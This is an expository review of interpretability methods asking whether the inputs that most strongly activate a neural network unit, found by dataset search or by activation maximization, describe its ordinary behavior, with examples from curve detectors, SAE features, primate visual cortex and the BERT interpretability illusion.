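# Do the inputs that activate a unit most describe its ordinary behavior?

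## Units, activations and extreme inputs

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, so nobody knows in advance what a given part of the finished network does. Interpretability researchers try to find out. One of their oldest techniques is to pick a single part, find the inputs that activate it most strongly, and infer from them what it responds to.

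The technique of finding the inputs that activate a unit most comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the search for an artificial neuron's "preferred stimuli" as the same method applied to a machine. But a network rarely receives such inputs, and researchers disagree about whether they also show what the unit does the rest of the time.

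### Four examples of a unit

A unit is any part of a network whose response to an input is a single number. That number is the unit's activation, written a(x) for an input x. The unit's activation distribution is the spread of its activations across a dataset. An input at the 99th percentile of this distribution activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the inputs in the dataset do.

The simplest unit is a neuron, one node in one layer. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos and tested it on 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. One neuron's value tended to be above zero for faces and below zero for anything else. The researchers plotted its values as two histograms, one for faces and one for other pictures, which together make up an activation distribution.

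Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, apply each detector at every position in an image, producing a grid of numbers called a channel. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 numbers each. Channel 151 responds to human and animal faces. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) treats a channel as a single unit by averaging its grid into one number per image. This loses information, since a strong response in one corner and a faint response everywhere can have the same average.

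A network that sorts images into 1,000 classes ends in 1,000 scores, and each of these outputs is a unit too. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw scores rather than the probabilities that softmax, the final step, computes from them. They avoided the probabilities because a drop in the other classes' scores is enough to raise the probability of one class.

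Neurons, channels and class outputs are parts of the original network, but sparse autoencoder (SAE) features come from a second network. Researchers train this second network to rebuild the activations of a chosen layer using only a few features at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, and researchers hope that each direction carries one meaning. A feature's activation is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero.

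Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token (a word or piece of a word), fewer than 300 features were active, so a typical feature's activations are almost all zero, with a thin tail of positive values. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the texts that activate it most strongly refer to the bridge, while texts about other monuments and similar bridges also activate it more weakly.

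### Two ways of finding an extreme

Dataset search is the simpler method, and it yields natural examples. A researcher runs every input in a dataset through the network, ranks the inputs by activation and keeps the top k. Usually k is small. Yosinski and colleagues displayed 9 images per channel, Le and colleagues displayed 48, and Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 texts. In current work on language models, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) keeps up to 12 snippets per feature, each extending at most 18 tokens to either side of the peak activation.

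The other method makes the input instead of looking for it. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, began from dataset search, remarked that there was no need to restrict the search to existing data, and recast it as an optimization problem under the name activation maximization. In the form now usual, the problem is to find

x∗ = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − R(x) ]

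that is, the input x for which the activation a(x), minus a penalty R(x), is as large as possible. The penalty grows as the input becomes less natural. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, penalized the sum of the squared pixel values. (Erhan and colleagues had no penalty term and instead held the overall size of the input fixed.)

The computation starts from an image of random pixels. For every pixel it finds how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly, and this list of sensitivities is the gradient. Then it moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation and lowers the penalty:

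x ← x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

where ε₁ and ε₂ set the sizes of the two steps. It repeats this until the activation stops growing or passes a chosen level. Training a network uses the same calculus, except that training adjusts the network's weights and here the weights stay frozen while the input changes. The recipe has lasted: *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets it out in nearly the same words as the 2009 report.

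The result is an optimized input, also called a feature visualization when it is an image. It may not be the true maximum, because gradient ascent can stop at a local one. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation. Without a penalty, gradient ascent often produces an image that looks like noise to a person, so much later work went into choosing the penalty R.

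Both methods also work on data other than images. Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, applied gradient ascent to a network that separates two kinds of simulated particle collision, each described by 19 numbers. Text is harder, because words are discrete and cannot be adjusted by small amounts. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoided this problem by training a copy of a language model to write the text. The copy receives a direction in the original model's activations and is rewarded according to how closely its text's activations align with that direction. On SAE features held out of training, a batch of eight such texts activated the feature 89% of the time, and for 30% of the features it exceeded the highest activation found in the corpus. But an automated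 explainer described the features less well from the generated texts than from corpus passages.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) shows optimized images alongside dataset examples for SAE features of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise over many time-steps. For one feature, the two kinds of input agreed, both showing human figures. But among the three time-steps where the feature's activity peaked, optimization reached the highest activation at the one where the feature was least active by the study's frequency count.

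### From the extreme to the ordinary

Natural examples come from the top of a unit's activation distribution, and optimized inputs often lie beyond it. Using either to characterize the unit therefore requires assuming that extreme inputs describe it well. Erhan and colleagues say only that the pattern that excites a unit most could be "a good first-order representation" of what it is doing. Roxlo and Reece assume outright that the most extreme inputs describe a neuron well, at least qualitatively.

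Roxlo and Reece also tested this assumption on one neuron. They took many synthesized inputs that activated it above a high threshold and built a crude formula from the patterns they saw in five of the 19 input numbers. The formula reproduced the neuron's behavior on the data reasonably well, which supports the assumption, but this was an easy case. A plain weighted sum of the same five numbers also did fairly well, so the neuron's activation must rise more or less steadily toward its extreme. For a unit like that, the inputs that activate it most are a good guide to its ordinary behavior.

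Ordinary inputs are those the network normally processes, with no selection for high activation. A description of a unit can succeed or fail on these inputs in three ways.

One way to test a description of a unit is to see whether a person who has it can predict how strongly the unit will respond to a new input. Borowski and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by showing participants reference images that strongly activate a channel, then asking which of two new query images would activate it more.

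A second test is whether the description correctly names what is in the input when the unit is active. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations of a feature on a scale from 0, where the description is unrelated to the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the text. A description can pass this test and still predict activations poorly. If a feature responded to half of all mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to nothing else, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be right every time the feature was active but would wrongly predict activation for the other half of the mentions. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds to text that fits its label.

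The name "face neuron" is correct, but it describes the neuron's behavior incompletely. The neuron's 48 strongest test images and its optimized input both suggested that it detects faces. Le and colleagues then tried 20 cut-off values for its activation and used the best one to sort the whole test set into faces and non-faces. This classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The neuron's activation therefore carries information about faces, but even the best cut-off misclassified nearly one image in five.

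The third test is whether the description predicts how the unit influences the network's output. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature that activated on many kinds of programming error, but they noted that this did not show any effect on the model's behavior. When they forced the feature to three times its highest observed activation while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. With the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both results are striking evidence of influence, but at strengths the features never reached in the data, and they leave open how much a feature matters at its usual levels. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for evidence of both what activates a unit and how it affects output. In their example, a neuron stands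 for "blue" if it activates on the word, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output toward or away from blue when someone manipulates it.

### A worked example

A unit's highest activations can be far above the rest, as in this invented example. In a dataset of 50,000 images, 50 show snow, and each gives the unit an activation of 10. Another 2,500 show dogs and no snow, and each gives 4. The remaining 47,450 give 0.

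| Images | Number | Activation of each | Share of active images | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 50 | 10 | 2% | 5% |
| Dogs | 2,500 | 4 | 98% | 95% |
| Everything else | 47,450 | 0 | – | – |

A hypothetical unit is active on 50 images of snow, with an activation of 10 on each, and 2,500 images of dogs, with an activation of 4 on each. Its top 50 images all show snow, even though dogs make up about 98% of the images that activate it and account for about 95% of its total activation. A similar pattern occurs in real networks. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose top nine images showed dog faces but which also responded, less strongly, to flowers.

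The label "snow", chosen from the top nine images, fails the naming test on 98% of the images that activate the unit. It correctly predicts whether a snowfield or a car activates the unit more, but someone using it to compare a dog and a car could only guess. Influence is less clear-cut. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a fixed weight, one snow picture contributes 2.5 times as much to the output as one dog picture, but over the whole dataset the dog pictures contribute 20 times as much as the snow pictures. Templeton and colleagues observe that the largest activations have the most impact on a model's behavior, which is true here for single images but not for the dataset total.

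A viewer who looks only at typical cases can also miss the unit's strongest response, which is to snow. Nine images drawn at random from those that activate the unit would include no snow about 84% of the time.

A multifaceted unit responds to different-looking forms of one concept. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of a grocery-store class output, which must activate for both rows of produce and a storefront. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, as the invented unit does to snow and dogs.

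Researchers disagree about which inputs best describe a unit. Some rely on optimized inputs, an approach *Feature Visualization* (2017) defends, because synthesis can separate what causes an activation from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. Others rely on natural examples, because the network actually has to process inputs of that kind. A third group holds that extreme inputs are never enough, and that a description must cover the whole range of activation, from weak to strong.

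## The case for optimized inputs

Erhan and colleagues turned to optimization because natural examples are hard to interpret. To describe a unit by the dataset inputs that activate it most, they would have to decide how many inputs to keep, work out what those inputs have in common, and guess which parts of each one matter, since only some pixels may contribute to the activation. Optimization returns a single pattern. For a unit in the first layer, whose activation depends on a weighted sum of the pixels, that pattern is proportional to the weights, so it describes the weighted sum completely except for its scale and a constant.

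For deeper units, gradient ascent is not guaranteed to reach the same pattern from every starting point. Erhan and colleagues tested this in networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels square. Most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation, and the pattern found for one unit mostly failed to excite the others. They concluded that a unit's response tends to have one dominant peak, and that displaying the input at that peak characterizes the unit well. When they enlarged the patches to 20 pixels square, however, the starts no longer converged. They suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple, and they doubted that high-layer units could be described so simply in networks trained on much larger images.

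The case that researchers now make for optimization rests less on a single peak than on cause and effect.

### The causal argument

The best-known version appears in *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who worked with InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They asked why anyone should synthesize images when a dataset is available to search. Their answer was that optimization separates the things that cause a unit's behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

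1. Natural images contain features that occur together, so an image that strongly activates a unit also shows things that have no effect on it.
2. Gradient ascent changes an image only in ways that raise the activation.
3. Whatever appears in the finished image is therefore something that causes the unit to respond.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument by covering parts of images and asking people to predict the effect. They illustrate the argument with dog eyes, which usually appear with dog faces. A row of dog photographs therefore cannot show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. An optimized image that contained eyes and no face would show that the unit responds to the eyes.

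Roxlo and Reece make the same argument about particle collisions. The collisions a network selects may differ from the rest in ways that only mildly correlate with what it selects for, so Roxlo and Reece ran gradient ascent from many random starting points. If one of the 19 numbers that describe a collision affects the unit's activation, the ascent pushes it in a consistent direction. Otherwise, its values stay about as random as they began, and the researcher can ignore it. The procedure uses no data except through the network's training, so any pattern in the results must come from the network.

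Suppose a unit's activation is a = e, where e is the strength of dog eyes in an image, and let f be the strength of the rest of the face. If f equals e in every photograph of a dog, ranking those photographs by activation puts strong eyes and strong faces at the top together. Gradient ascent strengthens only the eyes, because ∂a/∂e = 1 and ∂a/∂f = 0.

### How well the premises hold

Features often occur together in photographs, but seldom without exception. A million photographs will probably include some close-ups of eyes and some dogs with their eyes shut. By comparing a unit's activations on the two, a researcher can tell whether it responds to eyes or to faces without synthesizing any images. Co-occurrence is therefore a stronger objection to relying on a unit's nine top images than to using the whole dataset.

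When only the activation guides gradient ascent, it adds, by construction, only what raises the activation, but the resulting image is mostly noise. Olah and colleagues compare this image to an optical illusion for the network, full of fine-grained patterns that produce strong activations but do not occur in real life. They link these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Part of the noise seems to come from the network's design, since layers that skip or pool pixels create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The noise does cause the activation, but it is not what causes the activation when the network processes a photograph.

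Researchers suppress the noise with a penalty, and from then on the premise needs defending. In the example of the dog, suppose that the penalty discourages large values of e and f separately, so that gradient ascent maximizes

e − ½(e² + f²)

The solution is e = 1 and f = 0, an image of eyes alone, and the causal argument survives. Now suppose that the penalty also discourages eyes without a face, as a penalty would if it came from a model of what photographs look like:

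e − ½(e² + f²) − ½(e − f)²

The solution becomes e = 2/3 and f = 1/3. A face appears at half the strength of the eyes, although the unit does not respond to faces. The penalty has reintroduced the correlation that optimization was supposed to remove.

Olah and colleagues describe the same trade-off as a spectrum. Weak penalties avoid misleading correlations but produce images less connected to how the network is used. Strong penalties produce realistic images but may bring the correlations back. Dataset search is at the extreme strong end. Toward the weak end, a researcher can blur the image at each step, which removes noise but also some genuine edges, or require that the image still activate the unit when shifted, rotated or resized. Toward the strong end, the researcher optimizes through a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. These images look best, but it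 may be unclear what came from the unit and what from the generator.

Olah and colleagues used fairly weak constraints for their own images. They shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees at each of 2,560 steps. These operations contain no knowledge of dogs or faces, so the causal argument applies better to these images than to photorealistic ones. But they also took gradient steps on the image's spatial frequencies (how much fine and coarse pattern it contains) instead of its pixels, which changed the pictures considerably even though they were maximizing the same quantity. They could not tell whether this only sped up the ascent or also led to a different local maximum.

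Optimization can produce artifacts even without a penalty. Roxlo and Reece stopped each ascent once the activation passed a threshold, and many of their synthetic inputs clustered along a sharp boundary. They warn that this boundary reflects the threshold they chose, and that the activation itself probably rises smoothly across it.

Even an optimized image free of all such additions shows only something that is enough, in that image, to drive the unit very high. Something else may drive the unit on ordinary inputs. For the invented unit that responds most strongly to snow but far more often to dogs, a successful optimization would probably produce snow and leave out the dogs. The causal argument supports a claim about one cause, but a description of ordinary behavior also needs to cover the others.

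### Beyond the dataset

Olah and colleagues also use optimization because a dataset contains only what someone happened to collect. A researcher can use optimization to study how a given image would have to change to activate an additional neuron, or how a unit's optimized image changes as the network trains.

A researcher can also study units in combination. The activations of a layer's neurons form a list of numbers, and any weighted mixture of neurons is a direction in the space of such lists. Gradient ascent can optimize an image for a direction just as it can for one neuron. When Olah and colleagues added a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics, the optimized image was a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often gave interpretable images too, though less often than single neurons did. Olah and colleagues admitted in 2017 that they had almost no idea how to select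 meaningful directions. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to find them. Pairs and small mixtures also involve far fewer directions than the hundreds that interact when a network processes a real photograph.

Optimization can also find inputs that produce a moderate response. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* (2019) describes a network that predicts how fast neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire. The researchers adjusted images until the predicted firing rate reached a level they had set in advance, and repeated this at several levels for the same cell. In practice, though, most researchers optimize for the highest response they can get.

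Olah and colleagues, who wrote the best-known defense of optimized inputs, acknowledged that these inputs show less of a unit's range than dataset examples do. They counted it as a big advantage of dataset examples that a researcher can look across the whole spectrum of activation, whereas optimization generally yields one extremely positive example and perhaps one extremely negative one. Adding a term that rewards variety among several optimized images helps, but it can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes. They wrote that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they advised forming a prediction about the unit from optimized images, then checking it against dataset examples.

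### Curve detectors

Few researchers have checked what optimized inputs suggest about a unit as thoroughly as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did in *Curve Detectors* (2020). They spent months on a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, concentrating on one, 3b:379. Optimizing inputs for these neurons produced images of curves every time, even with a term that rewarded variety.

The team took this as strong evidence that the neurons do not respond about equally to different kinds of image. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies the same reasoning to neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, since varied optimized images would probably show signs of any other patterns that activated them. This reasoning applies only to patterns that can activate a neuron close to its maximum. Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that a neuron could behave quite differently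 at lower activations, or could respond weakly to a second class of images that optimization never produces. They wrote that there is "no substitute" for a neuron's responses to the dataset when learning how it behaves in practice.

They started with the activation distribution. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and higher activations become exponentially rarer. They then sampled images from every part of the distribution, using the value the neuron computes before the network sets negative results to zero:

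| Value before negatives become zero | What the images tend to show |
|---|---|
| Highest | Curves like the one in the optimized image |
| Slightly positive | Imperfect curves: too flat, at the wrong angle or otherwise defective |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Most negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

For this neuron, the optimized image is a fair guide to the whole range of activations. Activation falls as the curve in an image departs from the optimized one, as people tend to assume when they look at a feature visualization. The neuron also supports the causal argument. Many of the photographs that activate it most are of clocks, so someone who had only those photographs might well call it a clock detector. The optimized image shows a curve with no clock around it, which correctly suggests that the neuron detects curves.

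Cammarata hand-sorted more than 800 images, drawn equally from each band of activation, without seeing their activations. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and the neuron was highly selective for curves when it responded strongly. But strong responses are so rare that they are invisible on a plot of how often each activation occurs. When the images are weighted by those frequencies, most of those labelled as curves gave a weak response or none. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves.

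They therefore weighted activations by size as well as frequency, to measure how much of the neuron's total activation came from each kind of image. Curves and imperfect curves together supplied 55%, so even for the neuron that researchers have studied most closely, a person looking at the photographs could see a curve behind little more than half of the activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by accident. To support this, they made pictures of what had activated the neuron in particular images, and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But those pictures were themselves optimized to excite the earlier neurons that had contributed to the response, so they are not an independent check on optimization.

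Drawings gave firmer evidence because the researchers controlled exactly what was in them. Simple drawn curves raised the neuron's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and the curves that activated it most had about the same angle and curvature as the optimized image. The response faded smoothly as the researchers rotated natural images of curves, and it hardly depended on color or brightness. The drawings also revealed behavior that nobody could have inferred from the optimized image. The neuron responds partially to straight edges in a narrow range of angles, and to corners when one side lines up with the curve it prefers. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations.

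In the follow-up paper *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers built artificial curve neurons by hand, based on their account of how the network computes curves. These neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of angles and radii. Such a match would have been unlikely if the account were right only about the inputs that activate the neurons most.

The optimized images also show unexplained short lines perpendicular to the curve, which the team called combing. One hypothesis is that many curved objects have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. If that is correct, the network has learned to use the lines as evidence of a curve, and they help activate the unit. Optimization can identify which features affect the unit, but not which of them a person would say the unit is meant to detect.

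In the next layer, the optimized image was not enough to explain one neuron, which appeared to detect upward-facing curves but also had a confusing response at two other angles. Dataset photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. The curve detectors were also a favorable choice, since the team picked them partly because curves are easy to draw and the neurons lie only a few layers from the pixels. They show that an optimized image can correctly describe a neuron's behavior across its whole range of activation, but not how often it does.

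### Optimized images in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists can search for images that excite a neuron or synthesize them, and in 2019 several groups tried synthesis on living animals. Some trained a network to predict a neuron's responses, optimized an image on the network, and showed the result to the animal. In mice and monkeys, these images usually drove the target neurons harder than the natural images used for comparison. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, used no model of the neuron. They recorded firing rates in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, while six monkeys looked at pictures from an image generator. An algorithm kept the pictures that produced the most firing, recombined and mutated them, and repeated this for up to 250 generations. In 25 of 46 experiments, the highest responses to synthetic and natural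 images differed significantly, and in 24 of those the response to the synthetic image was higher. Natural images that most resembled a neuron's evolved image, as measured by a separate network, also drew higher responses than images that resembled it less. This supports inferring a neuron's ordinary behavior from the images that excite it most, though the test compared only groups of images chosen for high, middling and low resemblance.

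Later work has found that ordinary tuning is broader than any single optimized image suggests. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, optimized images for the same neurons with two generators, one that makes textures and one that makes realistic objects. For one recording site in the inferior temporal cortex, the first search ended in a brown curved surface and the second in a bird on grass, and both drove the site about equally. Across sites, the paired images tended to share small local features and little else. The bird therefore came largely from the generator, which fits the worry about strong penalties. Wang and Ponce also note that one neuron may respond strongly to photographs of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. In the mouse, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance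 in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, synthesized 20 images per neuron that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the maximum response in their model of the cortex. The images produced about 75% of the maximum response on average when shown to the animals. For many neurons, one part of the image had to stay fixed while another could show any portion of a certain texture, which a single best image cannot reveal. Ding and colleagues then searched more than 41 million pieces of natural images for anything as effective, and only 0.006% of them reached the 85% level according to the model.

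## The case for natural examples, and how far they depend on the dataset

In Ding and colleagues' model of the mouse cortex, almost no natural image excited a neuron as strongly as the synthesized images did. This is a reason to study a unit's ordinary behavior with natural images, which resemble the inputs a network processes and produce activations that occur in use. A real photograph also cannot contain anything that an optimizer added, such as fine-grained noise or a bird that came from the image generator.

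Natural examples also leave fewer decisions to the researcher. Optimizing an input requires choosing a penalty, a step size, a starting point and a stopping rule, and each of these can change the resulting input. A dataset search requires choosing only a dataset, the number of examples to keep, and sometimes a rule for turning a grid of activations into one number. The search takes less computation too, because one pass through the dataset gives the activations of every unit in the network, while gradient ascent has to start again for each unit.

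Natural examples are therefore the obvious baseline. Optimized images take more computing and tuning, so they should describe a unit better than the nine photographs that activate it most. Borowski and colleagues tested how well each kind of image helped people predict a unit's responses, and natural images helped more. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) cites their result as a reason for setting optimized images aside.

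Real inputs are also easy to understand. Most people can see what is in a photograph, and a language model can summarize the passages that activate a unit most, which lets researchers label thousands of units automatically. Every natural example also has a percentile in the unit's activation distribution. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) recommends checking where in the distribution an example lies before drawing conclusions from it.

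They also retell an example from Ferenc Huszár in which the optimized input is unlike anything the unit normally responds to. Suppose a neuron responds to images of random static by measuring how probable each image is as random noise. Optimization may produce a plain gray square, which scores highest because every pixel has its average value. But random noise almost never produces a gray square, since thousands of pixels would all have to land near the average at once. A search through a collection of noise images would return static.

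### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos criticize both methods, natural examples included, for encouraging researchers to assume that a few striking inputs represent the unit, that the unit handles a distinct part of the network's task, and that it is typical of the network. A vivid picture gives a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. Researchers who judge pictures by eye may also select, knowingly or not, the ones that suit their account. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte raised a similar worry about hand-picked visualizations in 2015. Ranking a dataset removes some of this freedom because the ranking determines which images appear, but the researcher still chooses which units to show and what to call them.

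As a remedy, Leavitt and Morcos propose stating hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. The claim that some image strongly activates a unit barely meets this standard because it is nearly always true. Their example of a strong hypothesis is that a network relies on individual neurons that are selective for curves. If so, disabling those neurons should lower its accuracy on round objects, and disabling more selective neurons should lower it further. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, disabling a combination should do more damage. The results of such tests can count against a convincing label. Leavitt and Morcos cite a neuron that researchers had identified as tracking sentiment in text. When others disabled it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

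*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies their standard to current research. It finds that methods that intervene on a network come closer to meeting it, but that finding stable units with predictable effects is still difficult with them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a search for SAE features involved in translation across many languages. Of 22 features that passed a strict discovery test, only one had robust effects when researchers intervened on it.

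Researchers can at least run an easier test on a label drawn from natural examples, by checking whether it predicts the unit's activation on examples that weren't used to create it. Some recent work on images does this.

### Whole images and patches

Researchers usually interpret an SAE feature in a vision model by looking at the images that activate it most. The reasoning in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) is that concepts that keep appearing among a feature's top images are probably associated with it. One feature's top images mostly showed gulls and similar birds, while another's showed several kinds of birds with white throats and black eyes. A researcher can also start from an image. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the user selects part of an image, and the method finds other images in which the same features are active.

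Most current vision models are transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches and compute separate activations for each. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches has 196 of them, and a feature may be active on just one. In that case, a street photograph among the feature's top images gives almost no clue to what the feature responds to, and a viewer may settle on a prominent but unrelated object, such as a car.

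*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* labels about 6,600 SAE features by hand, from every layer of three vision transformers. Early-layer features were often active on only a few patches, and their top images looked uninformative. Displaying the patches that activated each feature most made these features consistently interpretable. One of them responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid and not split across several patches. Features in later layers draw on more of the image, and one responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

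Which images come out on top also depends on how a researcher scores a whole image. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one patch of an image and 0 on the other 195, for an average of about 0.05. A second image with an activation of 0.1 on every patch has about twice that average, so it ranks higher by average even though the feature barely responds to anything in it. Ranking by the strongest patch puts the first image higher.

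Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, select the ten images with the highest average activation for a feature, which favors images where the feature is active over a large area. They then test the feature patch by patch. One model captions each cell of a grid over each image. A language model receives the captions and activations for five of the images and proposes a concept. Given only this concept and the captions, a language model then predicts the activations in the other five top images and in five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A wrong concept can fail this test, though half the test images are still among the feature's top ten. The scores did not correlate with the usual measures of SAE quality, and those measures did not correlate with one another.

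Showing patches makes it clearer which part of an image activates a feature. It does not help if the dataset lacks other things that would activate the feature just as strongly.

### One neuron, three meanings

The main evidence that natural examples depend on the dataset comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model from 2018. They summarized each sentence by the 768 activations, one per neuron, that BERT's final layer computes at a marker placed before the first word. These 768 numbers are the sentence's coordinates in what researchers call an embedding space.

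Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia itself, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each neuron, the researchers ranked the sentences of each corpus separately.

In the Quora corpus, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 included three questions about the meaning of a song, each with the title in quotation marks. Someone who looked only at this corpus might have called it a neuron for song titles. In the question-answering corpus, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event, such as a stadium proposal in 2006 or an air battle in 1940. The novels suggested a third meaning, which Bolukbasi and colleagues did not name. In the three sentences they quote, a character takes something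 out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

To find out how common this was, the researchers chose 25 neurons and 33 directions at random. Each direction was a weighted mixture of all 768 neurons, and they ranked sentences by their position along it in the same way. Two annotators examined each set of ten top sentences and noted anything that several sentences shared in subject, wording or form. They also judged 29 sets of ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not how the researchers had selected it.

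| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top activations along a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The random sets of sentences rarely produced patterns as clear as those in the top sentences. Where annotators found a pattern for a neuron, an average of 6.8 of the ten top sentences fitted it, compared with 5.1 in the random sets. But the pattern often changed with the corpus, and annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because each list of top sentences suggests a single simple meaning, which disappears when someone searches a different corpus.

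They fully analyzed only the final layer, although an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the illusion occurs there too. The annotators also introduced error. At least one of them saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and the most generous annotator reported almost three times as many patterns per set as the strictest.

### Why the meaning changes with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora occupying separate regions of the embedding space. On a two-dimensional map of the space, sentences from each corpus formed a distinct cluster, and a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its activations.

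A made-up example with two dimensions instead of 768 shows why this matters. In it, a neuron's activation is a sentence's horizontal coordinate. Quora questions lie around (0, 0) and Wikipedia sentences around (0, 10). The Quora questions furthest to the right are about songs and lie near (3, 0), while the Wikipedia sentences furthest to the right contain dates and lie near (3, 10). Both groups give the neuron an activation of 3, although they are far apart vertically.

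The corpora yield different patterns because they occupy separate regions of the embedding space. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain why each corpus yields a pattern at all by pointing out that sentences close together in that space tend to resemble each other. The top ten sentences from one corpus lie at one edge of its region, where several may be neighbors and so share a topic, regardless of what the neuron responds to in general.

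They tested this by comparing two sets of similarities: those between a top sentence and its nearest neighbors, and those among the top sentences themselves. If the pattern comes from a local cluster, the two sets should overlap. The overlap averaged 0.026 for neurons and directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). The difference is statistically clear across all four corpora together, but in only two of them individually, and the overlap is small even where there is a pattern. Local clusters therefore seem to explain part of the pattern, but perhaps not all of it.

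The illusion persisted after the researchers removed the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest, and even after they removed the furthest 10%, so a few odd sentences probably weren't its only cause. Such sentences did appear often among the top examples. The furthest 1% accounted for 48% of all top-ten places in that corpus, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 different neurons.

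Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- For a *global* concept, there is a direction in the embedding space along which sentences about mathematics become more common, wherever one starts.
- For a *dataset-level* concept, there is such a direction, but it works only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- For a *local* concept, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

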